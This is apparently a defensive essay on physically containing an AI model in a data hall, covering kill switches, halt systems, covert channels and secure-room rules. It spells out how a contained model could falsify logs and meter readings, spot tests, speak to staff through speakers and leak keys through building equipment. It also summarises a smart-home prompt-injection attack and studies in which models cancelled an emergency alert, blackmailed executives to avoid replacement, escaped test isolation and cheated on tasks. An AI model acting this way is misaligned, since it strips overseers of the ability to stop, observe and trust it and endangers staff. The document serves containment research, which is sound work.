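A refinery or chemical plant usually has a control system that runs the process and a *safety instrumented system* that shuts it down if it detects a dangerous reading. IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety systems, generally requires companies to keep the two separate, but allows some sharing if the company can show that the safety system remains reliable enough. The rules for nuclear reactors follow similar principles, as does IEC 61508, the broader standard behind IEC 61511.

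For example, a storage tank's control system might read a level gauge and close the inlet valve when the tank is full. If the gauge sticks at half full, the control system keeps pumping. A shutdown system that read the same gauge would also treat the tank as half full, so it would not stop the tank from overflowing.

In December 2005, a gauge stuck in this way at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. The tank had a separate high-level switch, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock it needed after testing. Petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring 43 people. The depot had followed the principle of separation, but an independent safeguard still needs maintenance and realistic tests.

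Separation also keeps the shutdown system simple. Engineers often adjust a control program to save energy or handle a new product, and each change could introduce a fault. A safety program with one job rarely changes, so engineers can test it thoroughly and are more likely to notice an unauthorised edit. Many safety systems also use electricity to hold a valve open against a spring. If the power fails, the spring closes the valve and the process stops.

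IEC 61511 focuses mainly on accidents, but since 2016 it has also required a security risk assessment. The Triton attack showed the need for one in 2017, when attackers reached a plant's separate safety controllers over a network.

In Hall One, the process is the model's computing, and the shutdown system is whatever lets staff stop the model, observe it and get to its racks. The industrial rule would bar the model from commanding anything that those safeguards need. It would also bar the model from supplying the readings that trigger a safeguard, even if the model had no control over the safeguard itself.

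### What the staff of Hall One could lose

| Safeguard | What it needs from the building | What staff lose if the model controls that equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Breakers, and a true reading of whether they are open | The ability to stop the racks, or to know that they have stopped |
| Entering the room | Door controllers and badge readers | Quick access to the racks |
| Cameras | Power, a network and storage | A view of who is in the room and what they are doing |
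| Door logs | The access-control server and its clock | A reliable account of who entered and when |
| Alarms | Sensors, the BMS and speakers | Warning of real faults, or the ability to tell them from false ones |
| Safe conditions for staff | Ventilation, lighting and fire suppression | The ability to work in the hall without danger |

Cutting power to the racks is hard because data centres are designed to keep running through a power failure. If someone disconnected Hall One from the utility, the batteries would take over and then the diesel generators would start. To stop the racks, staff have to open the breakers between the UPS and the racks. If they do this from the operator's screen, they depend on the BMS both to send the command and to report the result correctly. Such reports can be false, as at Natanz, where operators saw normal readings while their centrifuges were failing.

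A handle that a person can pull and then padlock, as electricians do before they work on a circuit, avoids both problems. An emergency power-off button may avoid them too, depending on its wiring. Some buttons need their own electricity supply to open the breaker. In other designs the supply holds the breaker closed, so the racks lose power if the supply fails. These designs suit containment better, although they will cause some unwanted shutdowns.

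Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run on many machines, so there is no single plug to pull. Hall One is easier to shut down because it is only one room. On a site with twenty halls, staff would have to open breakers in all of them, and a model that controlled the power in just one could keep part of itself running.

Someone also has to be able to reach the breaker safely. Hall One's fire suppression system releases gas that can make the air dangerous to breathe, so an alarm sounds first to let people leave. A false alarm would also empty the hall, and a responsible manager would keep everyone out until the fire service or an engineer had checked it. Fire codes, which generally ensure that people can get out, don't guarantee that a technician can get in. The developer could reduce this problem by putting the breaker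 handles in the corridor and giving staff a mechanical key to the hall.

False alarms do harm even when nobody has to leave. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. A real intrusion may also look like a routine fault at first. During OpenAI's July 2026 incident, an internal software service that the models were using to bypass their isolation became unstable and stopped. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company began treating this as a security incident the next day.

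The loss of trustworthy records may be the most serious problem, because investigators need them to find out whether any other safeguard failed. Babcock and colleagues included trustworthy observation in their definition of containment, and building data can contribute to it. If the computer logs show that the model was idle one night but the power meters show the racks running at full load, investigators can tell that something is wrong. They lose this check if the model can alter both the logs and the meter readings.

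Meter readings lose much of their value as evidence if the model could have changed them, even if it didn't, because investigators who know this can't rely on the readings to clear the model of suspicion. The developer can avoid this by using meters that the model can't control and sending their readings through a one-way export to a server in another building.

### Two outages without an attack

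An ordinary accident in a building can quickly stop the computing inside it. On the evening of 27 November 2025, the cooling failed at a data centre run by CyrusOne in Aurora, Illinois, which hosts CME Group, the world's largest operator of futures exchanges. Trading in contracts on currencies, shares, government bonds and commodities stopped for more than ten hours. CME had handled around 26 million contracts a day the month before. It published no total for traders' losses.

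It later emerged that the chillers had failed because staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME had a backup data centre near New York but did not switch to it because early information suggested that the repair would be quick.

A fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 did much more damage. A lithium-ion battery from the backup power supply caught fire while workers were moving the batteries away from the servers, partly to reduce the risk of fire. Firefighters took about 22 hours to put it out. By the first count, 647 government systems were offline. The fire had destroyed 96 of them. It had also disabled the cooling, so officials switched off the other 551 to prevent overheating.

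A later count put the total at 709 systems. Two weeks after the fire, little more than a quarter of them were working again, and some were still down in November. The government also lost 858 terabytes of files that about 125,000 officials had stored on a shared drive with no backup elsewhere. The batteries, the cooling and the only copy of the files were in the same building, so the same fire caused all three to fail.

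As a rough estimate, if Hall One held 1,000 cubic metres of air and, without cooling, that air absorbed all of the racks' 1.16 megawatts of heat, it would warm by about one degree Celsius per second. The equipment would absorb heat too. Forty racks weighing a tonne each would slow the rise to about one degree every 18 seconds, but the hall would still be 20 degrees hotter after six minutes. Servers normally shut themselves down when they get too hot, but staff would have very little time to diagnose a fault.

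In both outages, the computers stopped along with the building. That is expensive but fairly safe for containment, because a model that isn't running can't do anything. A partial failure is more dangerous if it disables the monitoring and leaves the model running. Hall One could easily fail this way. The racks have batteries, generators and two chillers, while the computer that records the model's activity might be in a cupboard down the corridor with a single small air conditioner. The developer can give that computer better backup power and cooling, but it should also make the racks stop automatically if the recording stops.

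### Halt systems and the building

OpenAI applies a similar principle in its central halt system, Control Room, which also stops model output if it fails. If a power cut or cooling failure disables Control Room, the model therefore stops too, which makes this part of the design largely independent of the building. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job in which a model generates output. The computers that run the model regularly check whether they still have permission to continue, and 日本時事新聞 reports that a halt can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because they briefly reuse the last answer. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

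The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act, and that decision can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half more hours.

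OpenAI had promised faster action the month before. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company's new procedures gave its monitoring tools up to 30 minutes to issue an alert and its staff another 30 to show that the alert was false. If the staff couldn't, they had to pause the run immediately. The September case went well past that limit, and eliminating the last 35 seconds would have made almost no difference.

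Monitoring also misses some attacks. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, half escaped detection every time and only eight were caught every time. The figures come from a report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, but a developer should still assume that some misconduct will not trigger an alert. Separate evidence from cameras and power meters is therefore more valuable, and letting the model control those devices is riskier.

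Facility control creates two further problems for a safeguard that stops only a model's output. First, equipment keeps following its last command. If the model has just closed a valve, the valve stays closed after the model stops, so the BMS has to return to safe settings by itself. Second, staff may hesitate to stop a model that runs the cooling, particularly if the same chillers serve other halls. Without a tested fallback, they would have to either leave a suspect model running or stop it and risk a hall that could overheat in minutes. Google's system avoided this problem because local rules could take over at any time.

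*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes switches that would physically but reversibly disconnect a model's power and network cables, including when its computers lose contact with the administrators' console. These switches would be independent only if the model could not control them or the equipment that supplies them.

A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would put the safeguard inside the chips. As Axios describes it, each chip would need a valid authorisation to run, so an operator could stop a model by withholding it. This safeguard would not depend on doors or breakers in Hall One. Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says they need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

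### The AI Kill Switch Act

A US bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a developer to use those means. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, the day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the Hugging Face incident.

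*Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. The article describes these orders as a response to catastrophic harm from a deployed model, so they might not apply to a contained model that is still in training, although the incident behind the bill involved models in testing.

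The bill is not yet law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who is joining his party's House leadership, wants it passed before the new Congress meets in January. Otherwise, he will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers of the new Congress in November, but President Trump could still veto the bill. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that before the election he threatened to block Democratic legislation, but also that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that the Senate had no timetable for voting on a separate kill-switch bill from the Republican John Kennedy.

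DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the bill would have a company disable or throttle its own technical processes rather than use a physical switch, so the government would still rely on the company's cooperation. It would also rely on the company's building, since an order to shut down the model in Hall One would be useless if staff could not carry it out. The proposal also includes incident reporting and the preservation of forensic records, which are of limited use if the model could have altered them. Regulators could address both weaknesses by requiring developers to show that their halt systems and records would survive hostile use of everything the model can control.

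A switch in the building cannot stop a copy of the AI system that has already left. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to a page from his office. Stolen weights would create much the same problem, so a halt system can supplement the isolation boundary but cannot replace it.

### Would a model damage its own power and cooling?

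A model in Hall One needs the building's power and cooling to run, so it is less likely to wreck both chillers than to misuse the building in quieter ways.

But the model can run without most of the equipment that the safeguards use, such as cameras, badge readers, corridor lights and the air conditioner in the monitoring cupboard. It may not even need all of its own supply. If Hall One could run at reduced load on one chiller, the model could lose the other and continue. An interruption might not set it back much either, since developers regularly save a training run's progress and can restart from the last saved point.

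The objection also assumes that the model values its own operation and understands the building well enough to protect it. A model that pursued a high score on a single task might not care about the next task or the chillers. A well-meaning model could still make a mistake, as the staff and contractors in Aurora did when they caused the cooling to fail despite having every reason to keep it running.

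Cutting the power is an effective safeguard because the model needs electricity to run. As long as only staff can operate the breakers, they can use them to stop the model. If the developer gives the model control of the breakers, the model still needs electricity, but staff can no longer count on being able to cut it off.

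## Sensors, speakers and other equipment as channels

A model that controls a breaker or a chiller can change conditions in the hall. It could also use building equipment to gather and send information, without switching anything off. Through sensors, it could learn about the people around it, and through speakers and screens, it could communicate with them directly. Ordinary machines also give off sound, heat and radio waves that someone elsewhere might be able to interpret.

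### What sensors reveal about staff

Suppose the developer of Hall One gives the model a feed of building data so that it can help with the cooling. The BMS also handles the doors, so the feed may include data from badge readers and motion sensors because nobody removed it. Rack temperatures reveal little about people, but a few weeks of badge records would show who works nights, when the guards make their rounds and when only one person is in the control room.

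A model that sees the door records could tell when staff would be slowest to respond. It might also learn to recognise a test. If the same two evaluators badge in on the morning of every safety test, the model could behave well on those mornings and differently on others, and the developer's tests would no longer be good evidence of how it usually behaves.

Even if the doors and motion sensors are left out, equipment installed for other purposes can still detect people. Ventilation systems often measure carbon dioxide, which rises when people are in a room. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of leaks through sound by Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, mentions research that used sound to work out whether someone was in a room and whether they were moving or standing still.

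A cooling controller needs little beyond prompt readings from the racks, so the developer can usually withhold data about people. The developer should also check whether the model can read the temperature sensors that servers use to protect their chips, since it could use them to follow temperature changes in the hall even without a connection to the BMS.

### Planted text and the smart-home study

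Outsiders can also give a model instructions through the data it reads, including the manuals and work orders discussed earlier as a prompt injection risk. A 2025 study showed that planted text can lead to physical effects.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested three assistants built on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The assistants could read a user's email, calendar and documents, and operate household equipment. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and homes. They sent one of their own accounts an email, a meeting invitation or a shared document containing instructions for the assistant. Later, as the user, they asked the assistant an everyday question, such as what meetings were coming up. The assistant read the planted instructions along with everything else and followed them. For most of the attacks, an outsider would have needed only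 the victim's email address.

The study covers 14 harmful outcomes. In three of them, the assistant operated equipment in an apartment by opening the windows, starting the boiler, or switching the lights on or off. In others, it deleted calendar events, leaked information from emails, or started a video call that showed the user.

Nassi and colleagues rated each outcome with a method adapted from car security, which combines the likelihood of an attack with the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. They report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although only ten of the 14 ratings they list (71%) are that high. They rated opening the windows as critical because someone could then photograph the user at home, and rated the risk of a burglar climbing in one level lower, as severe. They rated the boiler and lights as high, noting that someone who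 was away might not notice for hours or days. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and a demonstration shows that an attack can work but not how often it would.

The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare fixes. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how the company trained newer Gemini models on examples of such attacks, added filters that look for planted instructions, and removed suspicious links from answers. The assistant also asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.

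Nassi and colleagues estimate that a full set of protections would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. They propose, for example, stopping an assistant from launching other tools after it has read outside material, unless the user agrees. Their estimate is based on lower likelihood scores, so it is weaker evidence than the attacks.

Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes such attacks as extremely rare but hard to defend against, and quotes a Google security manager who expects the problem to last for a while. The University of Hong Kong's alert *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* covers another malicious invitation, which bypassed Google Calendar's privacy controls and exposed details of private meetings.

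The models in the study are now old, and current ones may be harder to fool. But Google's confirmation step would be difficult to copy in Hall One. It relies on a user who can refuse an action, such as opening a window, and nobody would be available to approve the cooling changes a model makes every five minutes through the night.

The apartment windows opened because the assistant could both read text from outsiders and operate equipment. A developer can prevent this by never giving one model both abilities. In a building, even a temperature feed may contain text from outsiders, because building systems attach equipment names, alarm descriptions and operators' notes to their readings. In Hall One, the cooling contractor writes some of these. If the developer exports only numbers in a fixed format, outsiders can't use the feed to send text to the model.

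### Speech and screens

Developers normally exchange messages with a contained model through an approved interface that records both sides, so reviewers can check the record for attempts at manipulation. A model that could use the ceiling speakers in Hall One would have a second way to reach staff, and reviewers would have no record of what it said unless someone logged the announcements.

A spoken message from a ceiling speaker may also carry more authority than text in a chat window. Staff learn to obey evacuation messages at once, without asking who is speaking, because hesitating in a fire could kill them. They might respond the same way to an instruction to prop open a door or unplug a machine. The model would also be speaking to whoever was in the room, perhaps a cleaner or contractor with no training in dealing with it.

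The operator's screen creates a similar problem because it displays alarm descriptions and notes, which operators reasonably assume come from the building system or a colleague. If the model can write to any of these fields, it can send an operator a message without using the approved interface. A model that can only choose numbers can communicate much less, though it could still cause an alarm that brings someone into the hall.

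There is little direct evidence on how staff would respond to an announcement from the AI. Yudkowsky persuaded some gatekeepers to let him out in role-plays, but they knew that he was playing an AI and that they were supposed to refuse. A technician who heard an announcement would not have that warning, but would be free to walk away or call a manager.

The developer can avoid most of this by leaving the speakers unconnected to the model. A fire alarm panel can play a few recorded messages and doesn't need to produce new speech. The operator's screen can show the model's output as numbers and fixed codes. Staff should also call a named person before following any instruction from a building system other than an instruction to evacuate.

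### Covert channels and side channels

Announcements and screen messages use equipment built for communication, while covert channels and side channels use equipment that has some other purpose. The same path, such as Hall One's computing load, is a side channel if information leaks by accident and a covert channel if an insider, such as the model, sends it on purpose.

According to Wang and colleagues, researchers often confuse side channels with covert channels, partly because an attacker can provoke a leak on purpose. Wang and colleagues still count such a leak as a side channel if whatever gives the information away does so by accident.

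A side channel usually gives an attacker hints, such as when a machine is busy, and the attacker has to work out what they mean. A covert sender can use a much fainter signal because it can choose its message, wait for a good moment and repeat the message until it gets through.

The remedy depends on whether a leak is deliberate or accidental. A developer can stop a model from using equipment to send information covertly by taking away its control over that equipment, but the equipment may still leak information by accident as it runs. In most research on covert channels, the insider is malicious software that an attacker has planted. A contained model could itself be the insider, with no attacker involved.

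A developer often can't tell whether a model is using a channel deliberately. Odd fluctuations in Hall One's power use might come from an inefficient program or from an attempt to send a signal. Measures that block the channel work whether or not the model intended to use it.

### Sender, medium and receiver

Every channel needs a sender, a medium that carries the signal, and a receiver that can detect and interpret it. Removing any one of these closes the channel. *Whispering devices*, another survey, covers leaks through electromagnetic waves, light, sound and power consumption, and treats the electromagnetic ones as the most serious. Heat can carry information too.

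| Medium | How it can carry information | What the developer of Hall One could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Machines and speakers make noise that a microphone can pick up, including some that people cannot hear. | The receiver, by keeping phones and other microphones out of the hall |
| Light | A camera can record changes in screens and indicator lights. | The medium, by blocking every line of sight from a camera to the racks |
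| Heat | Computers warm the air around them, and nearby thermometers register the change slowly. | The receiver, by keeping detailed temperature records where outsiders cannot read them |
| Radio | Circuits and cables give off radio waves that suitable equipment can detect. | The medium, by shielding the room |
| Power lines | A computer's changing demand for electricity affects the wiring that supplies it. | Part of the medium, by filtering the supply, although slow changes still reach the electricity meter |

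Each of these measures closes one channel and may leave the others open. A thick wall that muffles sound can let radio waves through. Many measures are also easy to undo by accident. A visitor who forgets to hand in a phone brings a receiver into the hall, and a technician who drills a hole for a new cable may damage the shielding. Removing two parts of a channel is safer because a single mistake then does not reopen it.

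Racks can't run without using electricity and giving off heat, so the developer can't remove them as senders. It has to work on the medium and the receiver instead, or accept the drawbacks of holding the load steady. But the model can use speakers, valves and room lights as senders only if somebody connects it to them.

### How much could leak

At one bit per second, the terabyte of weights in the earlier example would take about 250,000 years to leak. Even over a channel that ran continuously at 1,000 bits per second without errors, the transfer would take about 250 years, far too long to be useful to a thief. Many published demonstrations have been slower than 1,000 bits per second, though some have been faster.

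This conclusion holds under fairly large changes to the assumptions. If the thief accepted a compressed copy half the size, the transfer would still take more than a century. A hundred such channels running at once would take two and a half years to move the full terabyte. Moving it in three months would require about a million bits per second, which is feasible with a network connection or a drive carried out in someone's pocket. A developer worried about bulk theft should therefore focus mostly on cables, drives and staff.

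Short messages, however, would take little time to send. At 1,000 bits per second, a page of 3,000 characters would take about 24 seconds, and a 20-page description of a secret training method would take eight minutes. Even the setpoint choices in the earlier example, which could carry at most about 900 bits a day, could send a 256-bit encryption key in about seven hours, although the weights would take some 24 million years.

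Encryption keys need particular care because a thief may already have an encrypted copy of the weights and need only the key to read it. The developer can keep keys in separate hardware that the model cannot query. Ideas are harder to withhold from the model, since a model that helps with research has to know about it. A warning or a request for help could be even shorter, and no practical limit on a channel's speed would stop a one-bit message.

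### TEMPEST and the US rules for secure rooms

*Emanation security* means preventing equipment from leaking information through the signals it emits. Governments worked on it decades before anyone wanted to isolate an AI model. Wang and colleagues trace it to the 1950s, when TEMPEST standards dealt with radio emissions from Cold War cipher machines. TEMPEST is now a common name for the whole field. Many of its standards are still secret, but public research has grown since 1985, when the Dutch computer researcher Wim van Eck published a paper on the subject.

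The US National Security Agency had a separate name, TEAPOT, for the study of emissions that someone provokes on purpose. The developer of a contained model has to consider both these and accidental emissions.

The United States publishes its rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) requires all such rooms in the intelligence agencies to meet uniform standards under Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the practical detail. Most of these rooms are offices, but the draft SL5 standard borrows from the rules for AI data centres.

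The specifications prohibit electronic systems that have parts both inside and outside the room, unless security or safety rules require them or an official approves them. If fire regulations call for a speaker connected to the rest of the building, all its wiring must enter the room at one point. A one-way system also needs an amplifier, presumably to keep sound from travelling back along the wires. Two-way intercoms are allowed only when absolutely necessary, and people in the room must get an alert when one is switched on.

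Ducts and pipes get similar attention because they pass through the walls. A duct must block as much sound as the wall around it, and one suggested design is a Z-shaped duct with a sound-absorbing lining. An opening larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of A4 paper, generally needs bars or a grille to keep people out. Metal pipes may need to be earthed or fitted with a non-conducting section so that they do not carry signals through the wall. Hall One would be easier to treat if its air handlers stood inside the hall, because the only cooling equipment crossing the wall would then be water pipes.

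The National Counterintelligence and Security Center treats wireless equipment as high risk, and several officials must approve it before it enters a room. Phones and other devices that can record or transmit need extra protection or must stay outside. Intrusion alarms must be separate from the fire, smoke and water systems. Industrial plants apply the same principle of independence to their shutdown systems.

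These rules have limits that matter for a contained model. The soundproofing standard is meant to stop people outside from overhearing conversations, and the agency states that it does not protect against deliberate interception with technical equipment. The rules also do not ban building management systems, but they require a record of any in the room and of every outside connection to the systems that serve the room, including remote monitoring and control. An inspector would learn about the cooling contractor's login in Hall One but would have to decide separately whether it was acceptable.

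The rules were also written on the assumption that the people inside have security clearance. Nobody expected a computer in the room to try to communicate through the air conditioning or speak to staff through the speakers that the fire code requires. Building Hall One to these specifications would give it good walls, but the developer would still need its own rules about which equipment the model may operate.

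The US government has been trying to raise ICD 705, its standard for secure rooms. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) described an update to the standard as the largest since 2010, with more radio shielding and new measures against leaks through electromagnetic signals, sound and vibration. They expected many existing rooms to need a complete rebuild. According to *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), a guest article published by the Security Industry Association, a January 2025 memo set a deadline of the end of 2028.

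That timetable now looks out of date. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, by Cushman & Wakefield, a property company that advises government contractors, reports that a memo of 4 May 2026 withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. Many contractors had built these plans around the 2028 date. The 2021 specifications remain in force until a revised version appears. Cushman & Wakefield expects the revision to be stricter and to apply to existing rooms as well as new ones.

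A compliant room costs several times as much as an ordinary office, according to the Security Industry Association article, and Cushman & Wakefield says that planning, construction and approval typically take one to two years or longer. Shielding an entire AI hall would probably be harder because its power and cooling supplies are much larger. Leaving the model unconnected to the speakers and valves costs almost nothing by comparison, but it does not replace shielding against signals that the computers themselves emit.

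### How far laboratory evidence applies

Most demonstrations of covert channels took place in laboratories, and the researchers usually had their own software already running on the isolated computer and a prepared receiver within range. Someone trying to steal information from an ordinary isolated computer would first have to get malicious software onto it and then put a receiver nearby. A working data hall is also noisy, its temperature changes for many reasons, and people walk about in it. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that these channels are mostly a curiosity and that developers should spend their money on locks and network security.

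This argument is good for an ordinary office but weaker for a contained model, because the model already runs on the isolated computers and nobody has to bring in a sender. The racks' own emissions may still be too faint or too irregular to carry much information beyond the hall.

Facility integration can remove that difficulty by giving the model a stronger transmitter. Chillers, air handlers and speakers affect a whole room, so their effects are much easier to detect than a computer chip's faint signals. The facility may already have a receiver too. Hall One's sensors run all day, the BMS stores their readings, and the contractor can view the records from another city, so nobody would need to hide a device near the building.

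The receiver could also be another model. Suppose the developer ran a second contained model in the next hall and connected both models to the same BMS. Each could affect equipment readings that the other could see, so they could exchange information even though no network cable joined their computers. If the developer tested the two models separately, it might wrongly treat their answers as independent.

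But a receiver also has to know what a signal means. A contained model that has never communicated with anyone outside may have no agreed code with them, and a contractor who sees an odd run of temperatures will probably suspect a faulty valve. This is a good reason to doubt that a model could easily use such a channel by itself. However, outsiders who can get text to the model could use it to agree on a code, which is another reason to limit incoming data to numbers.

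Laboratory work is therefore good evidence that these media can carry information, but weak evidence of how well they would do so in a particular hall. Before connecting anything, the developer's engineers could measure some of this directly by varying the racks' workload and checking whether the change shows up in the records that outsiders can see. They could then repeat the test with each piece of equipment that the model would control. If a change is easy to see, the developer cannot dismiss that channel on the grounds that it has only been shown to work in a laboratory. If the engineers see nothing, a more skilled observer might still find something, so the result would not justify leaving an unnecessary connection in place.

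## Whether current models could and would misuse facility access

A model could be able to misuse Hall One's cooling and never do so, or it could ruin a compressor by mistake. *Ability* is what a model can do when it tries, and *disposition* is what it tends to do when it has a choice. *Error* covers harm done by a model that was only trying to do its job. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others. When researchers tell a model to attack a simulated network and it succeeds, they learn about its ability to attack a network but not whether it would do so unasked.

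### The Cooling Tower simulation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking ability of advanced models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. Its Cooling Tower range involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete the attack without human help.

No model had completed the range by the end of April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did too. The first completions came in May. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

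Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The improvement came from a later version of the same model, so when a model is contained during training, a test of it may be out of date a month later.

The technology news site The Decoder explains that both models that failed in April got stuck on ordinary IT steps before reaching the control system. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking operational technology. If the developer of Hall One gave its model an account on the BMS, the model could skip much of the work that stopped these two.

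The May score probably understates current models. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would have nearly tripled between May and December. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already ahead of that trend. A developer with a less advanced model cannot rely on the model's lack of skill for long. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models only four to seven months behind the frontier.

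### What a range without defenders can measure

Nobody watches the network in Cooling Tower and there is no penalty for setting off an alert, so a model can try something clumsy, fail and start again. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would give an 83% chance that at least one works. In Hall One, the first failed attempt might bring someone to the control room.

A real network may also have no attack path. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, notes that AISI's other range, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, was deliberately built with one. By July, the most capable models were completing that range in six or seven of ten attempts.

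Some features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI is now building ranges with active defences, which should better show how models would perform against a staffed site.

Until then, the nearest evidence comes from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 model succeeded in every individual network-attack task but in only 52% of evasion tasks. It had no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is encouraging for a developer with a well-defended boundary, but a building network that runs traditional BACnet on old controllers is far from fully hardened.

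### Tests with real equipment, and tests of planning

Success in simulation leaves some doubt about whether a model could handle real machinery. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory of industrial equipment. The models had not seen the systems before, but they met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. Booz Allen sells security services, and a laboratory may be less well defended than a working plant, but the result makes it hard to argue that current models would need help to operate a chiller.

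Results on planning vary more. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 18 to 32%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the low scores reflect a lack of skill or a refusal to help. Even a complete plan can fail when someone tries to carry it out.

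Some people doubted the more dramatic claims about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This makes Mythos Preview less exceptional, but it also means two companies had models with about this level of cyber capability by the spring.

All these tests measure break-ins, but a contained model with facility access might do more harm by quietly learning about its surroundings or weakening its monitoring. AISI came closer to testing this in April 2026, when it ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a closed-off environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It did this without building sensors, and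 a model that could also read Hall One's door records would have much more information to draw on.

### The server-room scenario

The best-known evidence on whether models would misuse their access is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study that placed models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them tools and a goal. In one scenario, the executive in charge of shutting the model down was trapped in a server room, where the heat and lack of oxygen would kill him. An automatic call to the emergency services went through the model, which could cancel it. According to VentureBeat, the fictional company had intended this power for drills.

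Most of the models cancelled the alert when they faced both replacement and an executive whose agenda conflicted with their goal, according to Fortune (2025). In a separate scenario, where models could blackmail an executive to prevent their own replacement, the highest blackmail rate was 96%. Accounts of the study often cite that figure, but it does not apply to the server room scenario.

Anthropic called the server-room set-up "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would deploy current models that way. The programmer Simon Willison also singled it out as particularly contrived. The researchers had deliberately left the models no harmless way to achieve their goals, and the models generally preferred ethical options when they were available. Anthropic knew of no case of such behaviour in real use at the time.

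A test that removes every acceptable option cannot show how often a model would cross a line when it had a better choice, so Lawfare went too far in concluding that the models had virtually no hard red lines when their survival or goals were at stake. The percentages also describe models from mid-2025 and should not be applied to current ones.

The study undermines the idea that safety training alone would protect someone in Hall One. The models had received such training, and most still cancelled the alert. Anthropic attributes the harmful behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than a simple mistake, in passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). That judgement seems to rest largely on what the models wrote as they worked, which may not fully explain why they acted. Whatever the cause, the fictional company could have protected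 the executive by sending the alarm straight to the emergency services.

### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Later evidence is less artificial. In July 2026, OpenAI models got past the network isolation around their cybersecurity tests, partly through weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and reached outside systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI concluded that a main cause was cheating, with the models looking for answers to test tasks. Some of the 898 tasks may have had no solution (198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model), and the agents rarely gave up. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents set out to harm anyone, and some refused to take part because they considered the activity unethical. Others set aside their doubts when another agent told them to go ahead.

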